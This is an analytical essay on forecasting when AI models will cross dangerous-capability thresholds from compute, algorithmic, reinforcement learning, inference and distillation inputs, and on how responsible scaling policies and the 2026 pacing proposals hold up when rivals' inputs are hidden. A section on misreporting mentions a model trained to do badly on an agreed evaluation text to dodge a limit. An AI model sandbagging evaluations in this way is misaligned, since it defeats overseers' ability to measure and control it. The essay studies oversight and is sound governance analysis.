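The model gained 10 points last time and has 10 left, so the next run reaches the danger level if compute grows by at least as much as it did last time. The break-even value is therefore 20. The author could publish this as: "We assume that training compute grew 50-fold to 200-fold between our last two models. If it grew less than 20-fold, this decision is wrong."

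Whether 20 is far enough from 100 depends on where the 100 came from. The ratio of two of Epoch AI's most reliable compute estimates is uncertain by a factor of 4.7 in either direction, so if the 100 is such a ratio, there is about a 4 percent chance that the true growth was below 20-fold. If both estimates come from Epoch's middle category, the chance is about 21 percent, and the author should get better information before allowing the run.

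The break-even value also depends on the other numbers in the formula. If weak elicitation hid 2 points of the newer model's ability and its true score is 52, the last step gained 12 points and only 8 remain before the threshold of 60. The break-even value then rises to 89-fold, which leaves little margin below the assumed 100-fold. Two errors can also push the forecast past the threshold together when neither would alone. The forecast is 58.1 if the last step was really 40-fold, 58.5 if the next run grows 50-fold instead of 20-fold, and 60.6 if both happen.

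The straight line needs a separate check, because a score capped at 100 must flatten near the top. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives the shape of the curve from a simple model in which an answer is right only if every token in it is right. The share of wrong answers is then roughly the error per token times the number of tokens. The error per token shrinks as a power of compute, so the logarithm of the error rate falls linearly with the logarithm of compute. With commonly used scaling figures, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute.

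An author can convert scores to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and draw the line through those. This changes little in the example because the scores are near 50. The forecasts become 56.6 and 68.0, and the break-even value is still 20. The conversion matters much more when models still do badly on a test. Suppose the scores are 5 and 10, the danger level is 20, and compute grew tenfold in the last step. For a 20-fold larger run, the developer continues if the rule uses the straight line, which forecasts 16.5, but stops if it uses the log-odds line, which forecasts 22.7.

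### Stopping when there was no need

The assumed growth can also be too low. Suppose an auditor knows only about pretraining and estimates that compute grew fivefold between the two models, but the developer also used so much compute on synthetic data that the true growth was 100-fold. The auditor forecasts a score of 68.6 and stops a run that would have scored 56.5.

The auditor's mistake would limit the developer to a fivefold increase before the danger level, when the true figure was 100-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, a fivefold increase takes about 14 months and a 100-fold increase takes more than three years. The developer therefore has a reason to disclose its compute and correct the error. A developer whose compute grew less than the auditor assumed has a reason to withhold the figure, so if a developer refuses to disclose its compute, the auditor should suspect that the figure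 would not help it.

### When a better algorithm explains the gain

Suppose the developer does disclose its compute, and that compute grew only fivefold in the last step. The forecast of 68.6 assumes that compute produced the whole 10-point gain, but a better algorithm could have produced part of it.

Suppose earlier models had shown that a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points. A fivefold increase should then have added 3.5 points, which leaves a surplus of 6.5. On this reading, the developer found methods that made each operation 20 times as effective. The developer will keep using these methods for the next model, but may not improve on them. If they don't improve, the 20-fold increase in compute adds 6.5 points and the forecast is 56.5. If they improve by the same factor again, the forecast is 63.0.

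Compute alone therefore doesn't settle the decision, even when everyone knows the exact figure. The author also needs a second break-even value, for the next gain from algorithms. Here it is fivefold, because a gain of that size is worth the remaining 3.5 points.

If nobody knows how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds, the decision depends first on whether the gain from algorithms is likely to repeat. If it is, the developer has to stop whatever that number is, because the last step gained 10 points with a fivefold increase in compute and the next step increases compute by more. If it isn't, the developer may continue as long as a tenfold increase adds less than 7.7 points.

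Researchers have the same difficulty with real models, because compute and algorithms have improved together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. A tenfold increase in compute raised capability on this scale by about 0.41 units in the first Llama family, 0.46 in Llama 2 and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. They couldn't explain why the last figure was so low.

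A developer can run the same kind of comparison for its own rule by training several small models with one method. But the Llama slopes differ by a factor of about 1.7, enough to reverse the decision in the example. If the true slope were 8.3 instead of 5, the forecast would be 60.8 even if algorithms improved no further.

Small models may also be a poor guide to large ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related compute to scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro for 809 models. Among the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log-odds of a correct answer for the smaller half of them but only 0.47 for the larger half. Applying the small models' slope to a large run would probably mean stopping too early.

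A 20-fold gain in efficiency doesn't necessarily require a breakthrough. Mertens and colleagues found differences of that size within single companies. After allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, and 186 times as much on a mathematics test. Errors in the compute figures probably account for some of this spread. Even so, an author shouldn't treat a surplus as a one-time event just because it is large.

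Whether such a gain repeats may also depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the move to the transformer (the design used in nearly all current language models) and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both changes save more compute in larger runs. The 88 percent figure is measured in logarithms and relies partly on extrapolation.

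If the developer's new method works like this, it will help a model 20 times larger more than it helped the last one, even if nobody invents anything new, and the forecast of 56.5 will be too low. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, where the best scores of newly tested models had risen mainly at the high-compute end. But progress of this kind would slow if compute stopped growing, so an author who expects a pause in scaling shouldn't assume that algorithmic progress will continue at its past rate during the pause.

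### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's recent models show how easily a wrong assumption about compute can enter a forecast. The company used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) concluded that GPT-5 was an exception and had very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. OpenAI has not published either figure. The comparison covers only the final training runs, and with experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop.

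An observer who assumed the usual increase in pretraining compute would have expected GPT-5 to be far larger. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, put the pretraining compute of a GPT-5 on the old trend at 10^27 FLOP. Since many users found GPT-5 only modestly better than the models they already had, the observer would naturally have concluded that 100 times the compute now improved models very little. According to the forum post *GPT 5 the reverse DeepSeek moment*, people in Washington were quickly deciding that GPT-5 was a failure and that AI capabilities would not improve much more. The post disputes this because GPT-5's reasoning versions were the best models in their class.

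The capability scale of Ho and colleagues makes it possible to run the stress test on this case. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. If compute had grown 100-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, each tenfold increase would have added about 0.5 units, and another tenfold increase would raise the score to about 3.2. But GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. If GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, the gain was more than 1.05 units per tenfold increase, and another tenfold increase would raise the score to at least 3.7. This half-unit difference is about a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured for the best models.

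However, compute can't explain the gain, because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 by 0.56 units while using less compute. At the average Llama slope, a tenfold increase would have added only about 0.4 of the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Another input must have supplied most of the rest. A successor to GPT-5 with ten times the compute would score about 3.7 if that input contributed as much again, and about 3.0 if it added nothing. The mistaken observer's forecast of 3.2 lies between the two, so it could have turned out roughly right by accident.

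Epoch AI identifies the other input as reasoning training, reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem at length. It roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer who spends $2 million on post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining to match what previously took $200 million. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and had not yet learned to apply the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it used them on a smaller one.

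GPT-4.5's results don't show that pretraining had stopped working. The blogger tmychow estimated the effect of compute from Meta's Llama 3 models and found GPT-4.5 on or above the resulting trend line. That comparison is generous because it assumes no gain from two years of better algorithms. Mertens and colleagues, however, judged GPT-4.5 an inefficient model. They estimated that compute alone should have raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 2.9 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, but the actual rise was 2.5, even with help from better methods.

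Their verdict depends on how much compute was used to train GPT-4.5, which is hidden. They put it at 10^27.6 FLOP, but their figures for large closed models came from an outside website, and they acknowledge that these are very uncertain. On the old trend, GPT-5 would use 10^27 FLOP, which implies about 10^25 for GPT-4 and so about 10^26 for a model with ten times as much compute as GPT-4. If GPT-4.5 used 10^26, then by their slope compute contributed about 1.7 instead of 2.9. Compute would then explain two thirds of the gain instead of more than all of it, and the apparent inefficiency would nearly disappear.

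One wrong figure wouldn't overturn their broader result that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance, and they still found compute to be the main driver after removing the website's estimates. But their data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, for which they had no inference compute figures, so the result provides little evidence about GPT-5.

Later models contradicted the view that progress had stalled. METR's estimates of the time horizon rose from just over two hours for GPT-5 to at least 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the later estimate was not robust. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released over the following seven months, and with three of Anthropic's models. All of them had the same tools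 and limits, and later models reliably solved more tasks on every benchmark used for the comparison. On difficult mathematics, GPT-5 soon stopped benefiting from more inference compute, while the later models generally kept improving.

These results show continued progress, but not how much of it came from compute. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because reasoning training would soon take up too much of the budget to keep growing so quickly. OpenAI's log-perplexity scores are consistent with that expectation. They changed little up to GPT-5.2, then fell clearly for a later, unnamed model. However, better pretraining methods could also have lowered the scores.

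### Reinforcement learning compute

In the invented example, the original assumptions give a forecast of 56.5, so any other input that adds more than 3.5 points reverses the decision. Reasoning training alone could do this. If the developer first uses it in the next model, and it is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, it adds 5 points, raising the forecast to 61.5.

Reinforcement learning may use too little compute to be noticed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning to make its reasoning model R1-Zero. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), that was 3.75 percent of the pretraining compute. If pretraining stays constant, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from that level raises total training compute by only about a third, and it takes an 84-fold increase to quadruple the total. Epoch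 AI cites an estimate that reinforcement learning compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a rule that requires a new test when total compute quadruples might not require one for nearly eight months.

Reinforcement learning also follows a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes results that rise towards a ceiling:

pass rate = starting rate + (ceiling − starting rate) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

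where C is the reinforcement learning compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how quickly it improves. Suppose the starting rate is 40 percent, the ceiling is 70 percent and B is 1. The model reaches 55 percent at C_mid, 67.3 percent with ten times as much compute and 69.7 percent with a hundred times as much. A developer that expected the second tenfold increase to add as much as the first would forecast almost 80 percent, and might stop for no reason.

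However, the ceiling depends on the method. If the developer switches to a method with a ceiling of 90 percent, the old curve no longer gives an upper limit. The developer can usually predict the new ceiling early in training, because curves fitted to the early part of a 100,000 chip-hour run closely predicted its final result. An outsider without the training records cannot make that prediction. The curves also describe performance on new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, so performance on a test of dangerous capability could follow a different curve.

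The effect also depends on the skill. Zhang and colleagues found that models fresh from pretraining scored close to the best post-trained models with the same compute on knowledge tests, but far behind them on mathematics and following instructions. A rule about planning cyberattacks should therefore allow more for post-training than a rule about recalling facts.

### Inference compute

More inference compute can change an existing model's result. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half of the attempts, the models also received feedback on whether each answer was right. The last column below converts the average gains to a common scale, assuming that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney,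 2025) derives such a relationship from a mathematical model of reasoning.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
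| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The common scale matters most for TerminalBench, where the budget rose by only 37 percent. The gain looks negligible, but all six models were still improving at the limit. All ten models in a separate set of cybersecurity tasks were also still improving at their limit, even with 50 million tokens.

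If the test in the invented example behaved like FrontierMath, a budget ten times larger would raise the existing model's score from 50 to 61.7, which is above the danger level, before any new training run. If it behaved like SWE-Bench Pro, the same increase would add about 1 point and leave the decision unchanged. Testing the current model at two or three budgets can show which benchmark the test resembles.

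These averages are rough. The models' gains varied by about as much as the average gain, on only 12 FrontierMath problems. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was right. A user who can't tell which answer is right would do worse, although someone attacking a computer system often finds out immediately whether an attempt worked.

A limited budget can also hide how fast models are improving, because newer models tend to make better use of a large budget. Suppose a larger budget would add 3 points to both models in the example. The scores become 43 and 53, and the forecast is 59.5, so the developer continues. If the budget instead adds 1 point to the older model and 5 to the newer one, the scores become 41 and 55, and the forecast is 64.1. The developer then does not continue, even though the average gain is still 3 points. McFadyen and colleagues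 therefore recommend comparing generations over a wide range of matching budgets.

A large compute budget is not enough if the evaluator uses it badly. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five inexpensive models two or four times their usual compute on 350 tasks. When a model wrote three answers to a programming task and then chose between them, its average score was 8.6 points lower than when it answered once, largely because it often failed to return a usable choice. Keeping the first available answer in those cases raised the average to 3.6 points above answering once. Choosing the program that passed the most sample tests worked better still, giving 453 correct submissions out of 500 instead of 376 from the same sets of answers.

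The differences between tasks were just as large. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score in mathematics rose from 76.7 to 86.7 percent, though Claude Opus 5.5 got 95 percent answering once. On tasks that required using several apps, extra planning made some models much worse, mostly because they failed to complete the steps of the procedure. An evaluator who tries only one way of using the extra compute could easily conclude that it doesn't help. For a safety test, the evaluator should try several ways and keep the best result.

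### Distillation

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress because these models also benefit from their teachers' compute. There is less direct evidence for distillation's effect on scores than for the effect of inference compute, but one comparison shows how misleading the compute figure can be.

Mertens and colleagues looked for the least compute with which a major developer's model had scored at least 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, after correction for guessing. An early Google model scored 16.6 percent with 10^23.1 FLOP. NVIDIA's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0 percent with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth as much. Based on compute alone, their slope would have predicted a score below 5 percent. But NVIDIA made Minitron by cutting down a larger model it had already trained and using that model as the teacher. The 10^21.4 FLOP leaves out the larger model's training,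 so distillation probably accounts for much of what looks like better efficiency. The comparison can't separate distillation's effect from other improvements in method.

In the invented example, suppose compute did grow 100-fold in the last step, but 4 of the 10 points came from a teacher. Compute then added only 6 points, or 3 per tenfold increase. If the next model gets no further benefit from a teacher, the forecast falls from 56.5 to 53.9. A better teacher would reverse the decision only if it added more than 6.1 points.

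The developer could get them without a larger run by training another model with the same compute and a much stronger teacher. A rule that requires new tests only after compute has grown would not apply, so the rule should also require a test whenever the developer changes the teacher. If the teacher scores above 60, the developer should not rely on a forecast from the student's compute, and should test the student before using it or continuing to scale.

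## Making the commitment hold when rivals' inputs are unknown

A trigger level does nothing unless the developer stops when a model reaches it. By then the developer may have spent a great deal, and it will rarely know how close its competitors are. Whether the commitment holds depends mainly on who may amend it, how much notice they must give, who decides that a model has reached the trigger, and whether the duty to stop depends on what competitors do. Anthropic's policy is a useful case study because the company has changed its position on several of these points since 2023 and published its reasons.

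### Who amends the rule and who applies it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) leaves amendments to the chief executive, a designated officer and the board, as version 2.2 did, but lets the company publish a new text on the day it takes effect instead of beforehand. If the board agreed, Anthropic could find that a model had crossed a threshold and adopt a looser one the same day.

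A notice period would prevent this. It only needs to cover amendments that loosen the rule, since there is no reason to delay amendments that tighten it. For example, a rule could require 90 days' notice, with no exemption for models whose training had already begun.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes made it stricter. In April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that the board consults on amendments, gained the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But three of the four amendments after version 3.0 also changed how the policy defines a capability threshold.

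The threshold for automated AI research shows how much the wording matters. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, a doubled pace means about 81-fold growth in a year.

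The July amendment added that steady overall progress does not count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend may continue without accelerating. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. That finding alone would not meet the July definition, which also requires progress at double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed significantly, so the choice of baseline can matter as much as the measurement.

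The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk assessment, and the officer also settles questions of interpretation. Anthropic has to bring in outside reviewers only if the trust asks for a review, or if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. Reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't block a decision, and Anthropic doesn't have to wait for them before deciding. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, and staff can report violations anonymously.

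Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy found several small lapses. Evaluators finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. In response, it doubled the interval between tests to six months and replaced the buffer with a requirement for informal estimates. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the buffer was the policy's safety margin, and Anthropic dropped it after finding that the buffer could not be measured with confidence.

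### From a pause pledge to a conditional duty

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If the company could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, it would have to pause.

The pledge always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, describes how it grew. In 2023, the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor heading for imminent global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort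 to persuade the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) narrowed what the company promises to do regardless of its rivals. Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but stronger measures, including security good enough to stop governments from stealing the weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it says are not hard commitments.

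An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors. "Highly capable" here means past the automated research threshold.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
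| Competitors at this level have strong safeguards | Strong evidence about every one of them | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Strong evidence that the competitor uses it | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor has weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but the policy doesn't require it to.

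### What a significant lead requires Anthropic to know

Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell which of these situations it is in. A rival's latest product shows roughly what the rival could do some months ago, but the lead depends on models the rival has not finished.

Epoch AI's error ranges for compute estimates give a rough idea of the difficulty. The table converts them into time, using Anthropic's estimate that effective compute grew 35-fold a year. The policy defines neither "soon" nor "clear evidence", so the last column uses assumed values of three months and 95 percent confidence.

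| Quality of the estimate of the rival's compute | Error in either direction | Error in months | Estimated lead needed before Anthropic must delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold | 3.7 | 6.7 months |
| Likely | 10-fold | 7.8 | 10.8 months |
| Speculative | 31-fold | 11.6 | 14.6 months |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that Anthropic knows how efficient the rival's methods are. Even so, Anthropic would need a longer lead than it is likely to have. In October 2026, Amodei wrote that holding back one model from February to June had probably used up much of "a several-month model lead", according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

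Suppose Anthropic's best estimate is a six-month lead, and the estimate is in the middle category. There is then a 26 percent chance that the rival will have a highly capable model within three months. Anthropic probably has a lead, but it doesn't have clear evidence of one, so it may continue.

Now suppose the policy required Anthropic to delay unless it had clear evidence that a rival would get there within three months. With an estimate of the same quality, Anthropic would have to delay until the rival appeared to be almost five months ahead. If Anthropic's estimated position is anywhere from 5 months behind to 11 months ahead, whether it must delay depends only on where the policy places the burden of proof. The 2024 exception required evidence to justify proceeding, while the 2026 duty requires evidence to justify delay, so Anthropic is now freer to continue when a rival discloses less.

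The duty also ends more easily than it begins. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead, but it may resume once it no longer believes the lead is significant. The delay itself shrinks the lead. If Anthropic starts 12 months ahead, counts three months as significant and stops completely while its rival continues, the duty ends after nine months at most, before safeguards that take 18 months to build would be ready.

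The duty to match competitors' safeguards is even harder to trigger, because it requires strong evidence about every competitor. If Anthropic had four such competitors, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of providing that evidence, it would have evidence about all four only 41 percent of the time. *Same Song, New Ticker* made a similar objection to an earlier pledge by Anthropic to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

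The conditions give Anthropic's competitors a reason to be open about their safeguards, since a rival that proves it is careful can oblige Anthropic to be at least as careful. But when both are close to the threshold, a rival that expects to gain from Anthropic's caution has less reason to wait for it, because the rival's silence about its safeguards removes the duty for everyone who relies on the same condition.

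### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. The argument also rests on the assumption that a pause would not change anyone else's behavior. Williams and Freund think a pause might have credibly signaled danger and led others to act.

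Anthropic also found its thresholds more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic used the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to do the same.

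Research ability caused a similar problem. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only the more demanding one for dramatically faster AI progress. Under the old policy, crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Version 3.0 no longer requires it, though Anthropic had published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway.

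Some of the future safeguards also looked unachievable for a company acting alone. Anthropic cites the think tank RAND, which judged that meeting its highest security standard for model weights was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined its own higher standards loosely enough to meet them, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

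Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also thought it had become unlikely that governments would regulate AI sufficiently. According to Williams and Freund, another justification for the change was that the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so meant very costly safeguards or a pause. This is a serious problem when the evidence is ambiguous. It is also an argument for having someone outside the company make the decision, which would have removed that incentive while keeping the pause.

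### Broken promises and a failed strategy

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He thought this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's commitments, but he credited Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said people who break promises should be held accountable.

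One reply is that the exception had always made the pledge conditional. Williams and Freund were less troubled by the loss of the pause for this reason, and because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they also say that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and didn't correct people who believed it. Version 3.0 also allows more than the exception did, because Anthropic can now be the first to pass a threshold. Mowshowitz points out that the exception applied when another developer was passing one without equivalent safeguards, so that Anthropic's own models would add little risk.

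A better defense is that the alternatives were worse. Williams and Freund consider two. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which it believed would mean losing its influence. Or it could have kept the pledge and used the exception when the time came, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk its own models added. Williams and Freund preferred an open change with more reporting, although their first reaction was negative. They still worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return.

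In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) had also warned that many if-then commitments were vague and lacked extensive justification. He compared such commitments to an early version of a product, which a company tries, finds fault with and improves. However, Anthropic called its policy a commitment, and its customers and employees had no particular reason to read a think tank article to learn how firm that commitment was.

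Mowshowitz concluded more broadly that the experiment in voluntary self-restraint was over and only statements of intent remained, but the record is more mixed. Anthropic credits its old policy with making it build stronger safeguards, which it deployed in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and California, New York and the EU later began to require them. So if-then commitments worked when one company could bear the burden of the response alone. They were much less successful when the response might have made the company lose its competitive position, which was the case where the pause pledge mattered most.

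Companies have slowed down without proof that their rivals were doing the same. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 despite a real competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic later delayed a training run. Both companies chose when to stop and how long to wait, so these cases show that companies can hold back voluntarily, but not that an earlier promise can make them do so.

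### The proposals of November 2026

Both companies have since argued for rules that would also apply to their competitors. OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would use perplexity alongside other evaluations to define a series of capability thresholds, and would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The test at the first threshold would mainly concern monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. OpenAI chose this because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

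OpenAI's reason resembles Anthropic's. It says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and it doesn't want caution to put a company at a disadvantage. But it doesn't say what level of monitorability would be good enough or who would judge it. It acknowledges that interpreting the standards will require some judgment.

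Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, relies on legislation instead. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. His proposed law would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself, and a way to control the pace of frontier development.

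To control the pace, Amodei would let the government stop a company from training or deploying a model that had passed a set level of capability if its safeguards had not kept up. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency would set the thresholds and that the essay proposes no values for them. Amodei prefers this to caps on compute. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he had already conceded in his September essay that companies might find ways around limits on inputs.

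Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would instead cap the compute that companies use for AI research and development (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions about which models to block. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models, but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so immature.

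Hidden inputs are a problem for both compute caps and capability thresholds. An agency that enforces a compute cap has to find out how many chip-hours went into research, and a company might record research as service to customers. A capability threshold is harder to state than a cap, but it is more closely tied to the danger. An agency that enforces one can judge a finished model without knowing the chip-hours, though it has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. If it wants to block training before the model exists, it also needs a forecast based on compute.

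### A company that misreports

Under OpenAI's proposal, a company could stay below a shared limit by reporting a worse perplexity score than its model achieves. An independent evaluator could catch a false score by running the model on the agreed text, but this test would miss a company that had trained its model to do badly on that text. A company could also exaggerate how well it can monitor its models. OpenAI asks in its statement that the standards be applied consistently but describes no inspections or penalties.

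Amodei's proposal has more ways to deal with a false report. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes evaluators with employee-like access as the key to verifying any commitment on pace. The framework Anthropic published in June would also require a risk report at least every six months and reports of serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A government agency could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei would also leave companies liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with the new law.

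Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi about these proposals, doubted that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company could not easily game. He noted that Anthropic had written one framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. He also reported that evaluators had not received the same access as employees, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect.

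The penalty has to make up for a low chance of detection. If a company expects to gain $2 billion by passing a threshold early, and inspectors have a 25 percent chance of finding out, the fine must exceed $8 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. If the chance is 5 percent, the fine must exceed $40 billion. At that point, the power to withdraw a model may deter the company more than any fine it could realistically pay. Public companies also risk legal consequences if they make false statements to investors. For this reason, *Same Song, New Ticker* accepted that Anthropic had probably moved its training run, even though no outsider could check the dates.

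### A company that stays out

A voluntary limit does not bind a developer that never accepts it. If an outsider passed the limit, OpenAI's participants would each have to decide whether to keep respecting it, the same problem Anthropic's lead condition was meant to solve. They may also need legal permission to cooperate, because an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to consider limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

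A law solves this within one country if it covers the right companies. Amodei would apply it only to frontier developers and make compliance compulsory, as in aviation and medicine, because a single company that broke the rules could endanger the public. The agency would still have to notice in time if a company too small to be covered by the law approached the threshold.

A national law doesn't bind developers abroad. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei also favors coordination with China, but gives it a smaller role in his November essay. If Lifland is right about how long safety research will take, even perfect enforcement of a threshold in one country might not prevent the danger.

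Better information about rivals would help in some races and not others. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a race between one leader and one laggard, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, both would prefer to pause but each fears the other will cheat, so verification could help. In another, the leader pauses while the laggard speeds up to overtake it. In the model, this outcome ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it gets fewer chips. Showing the leader exactly how much compute the laggard has would only confirm that the leader is right to worry.

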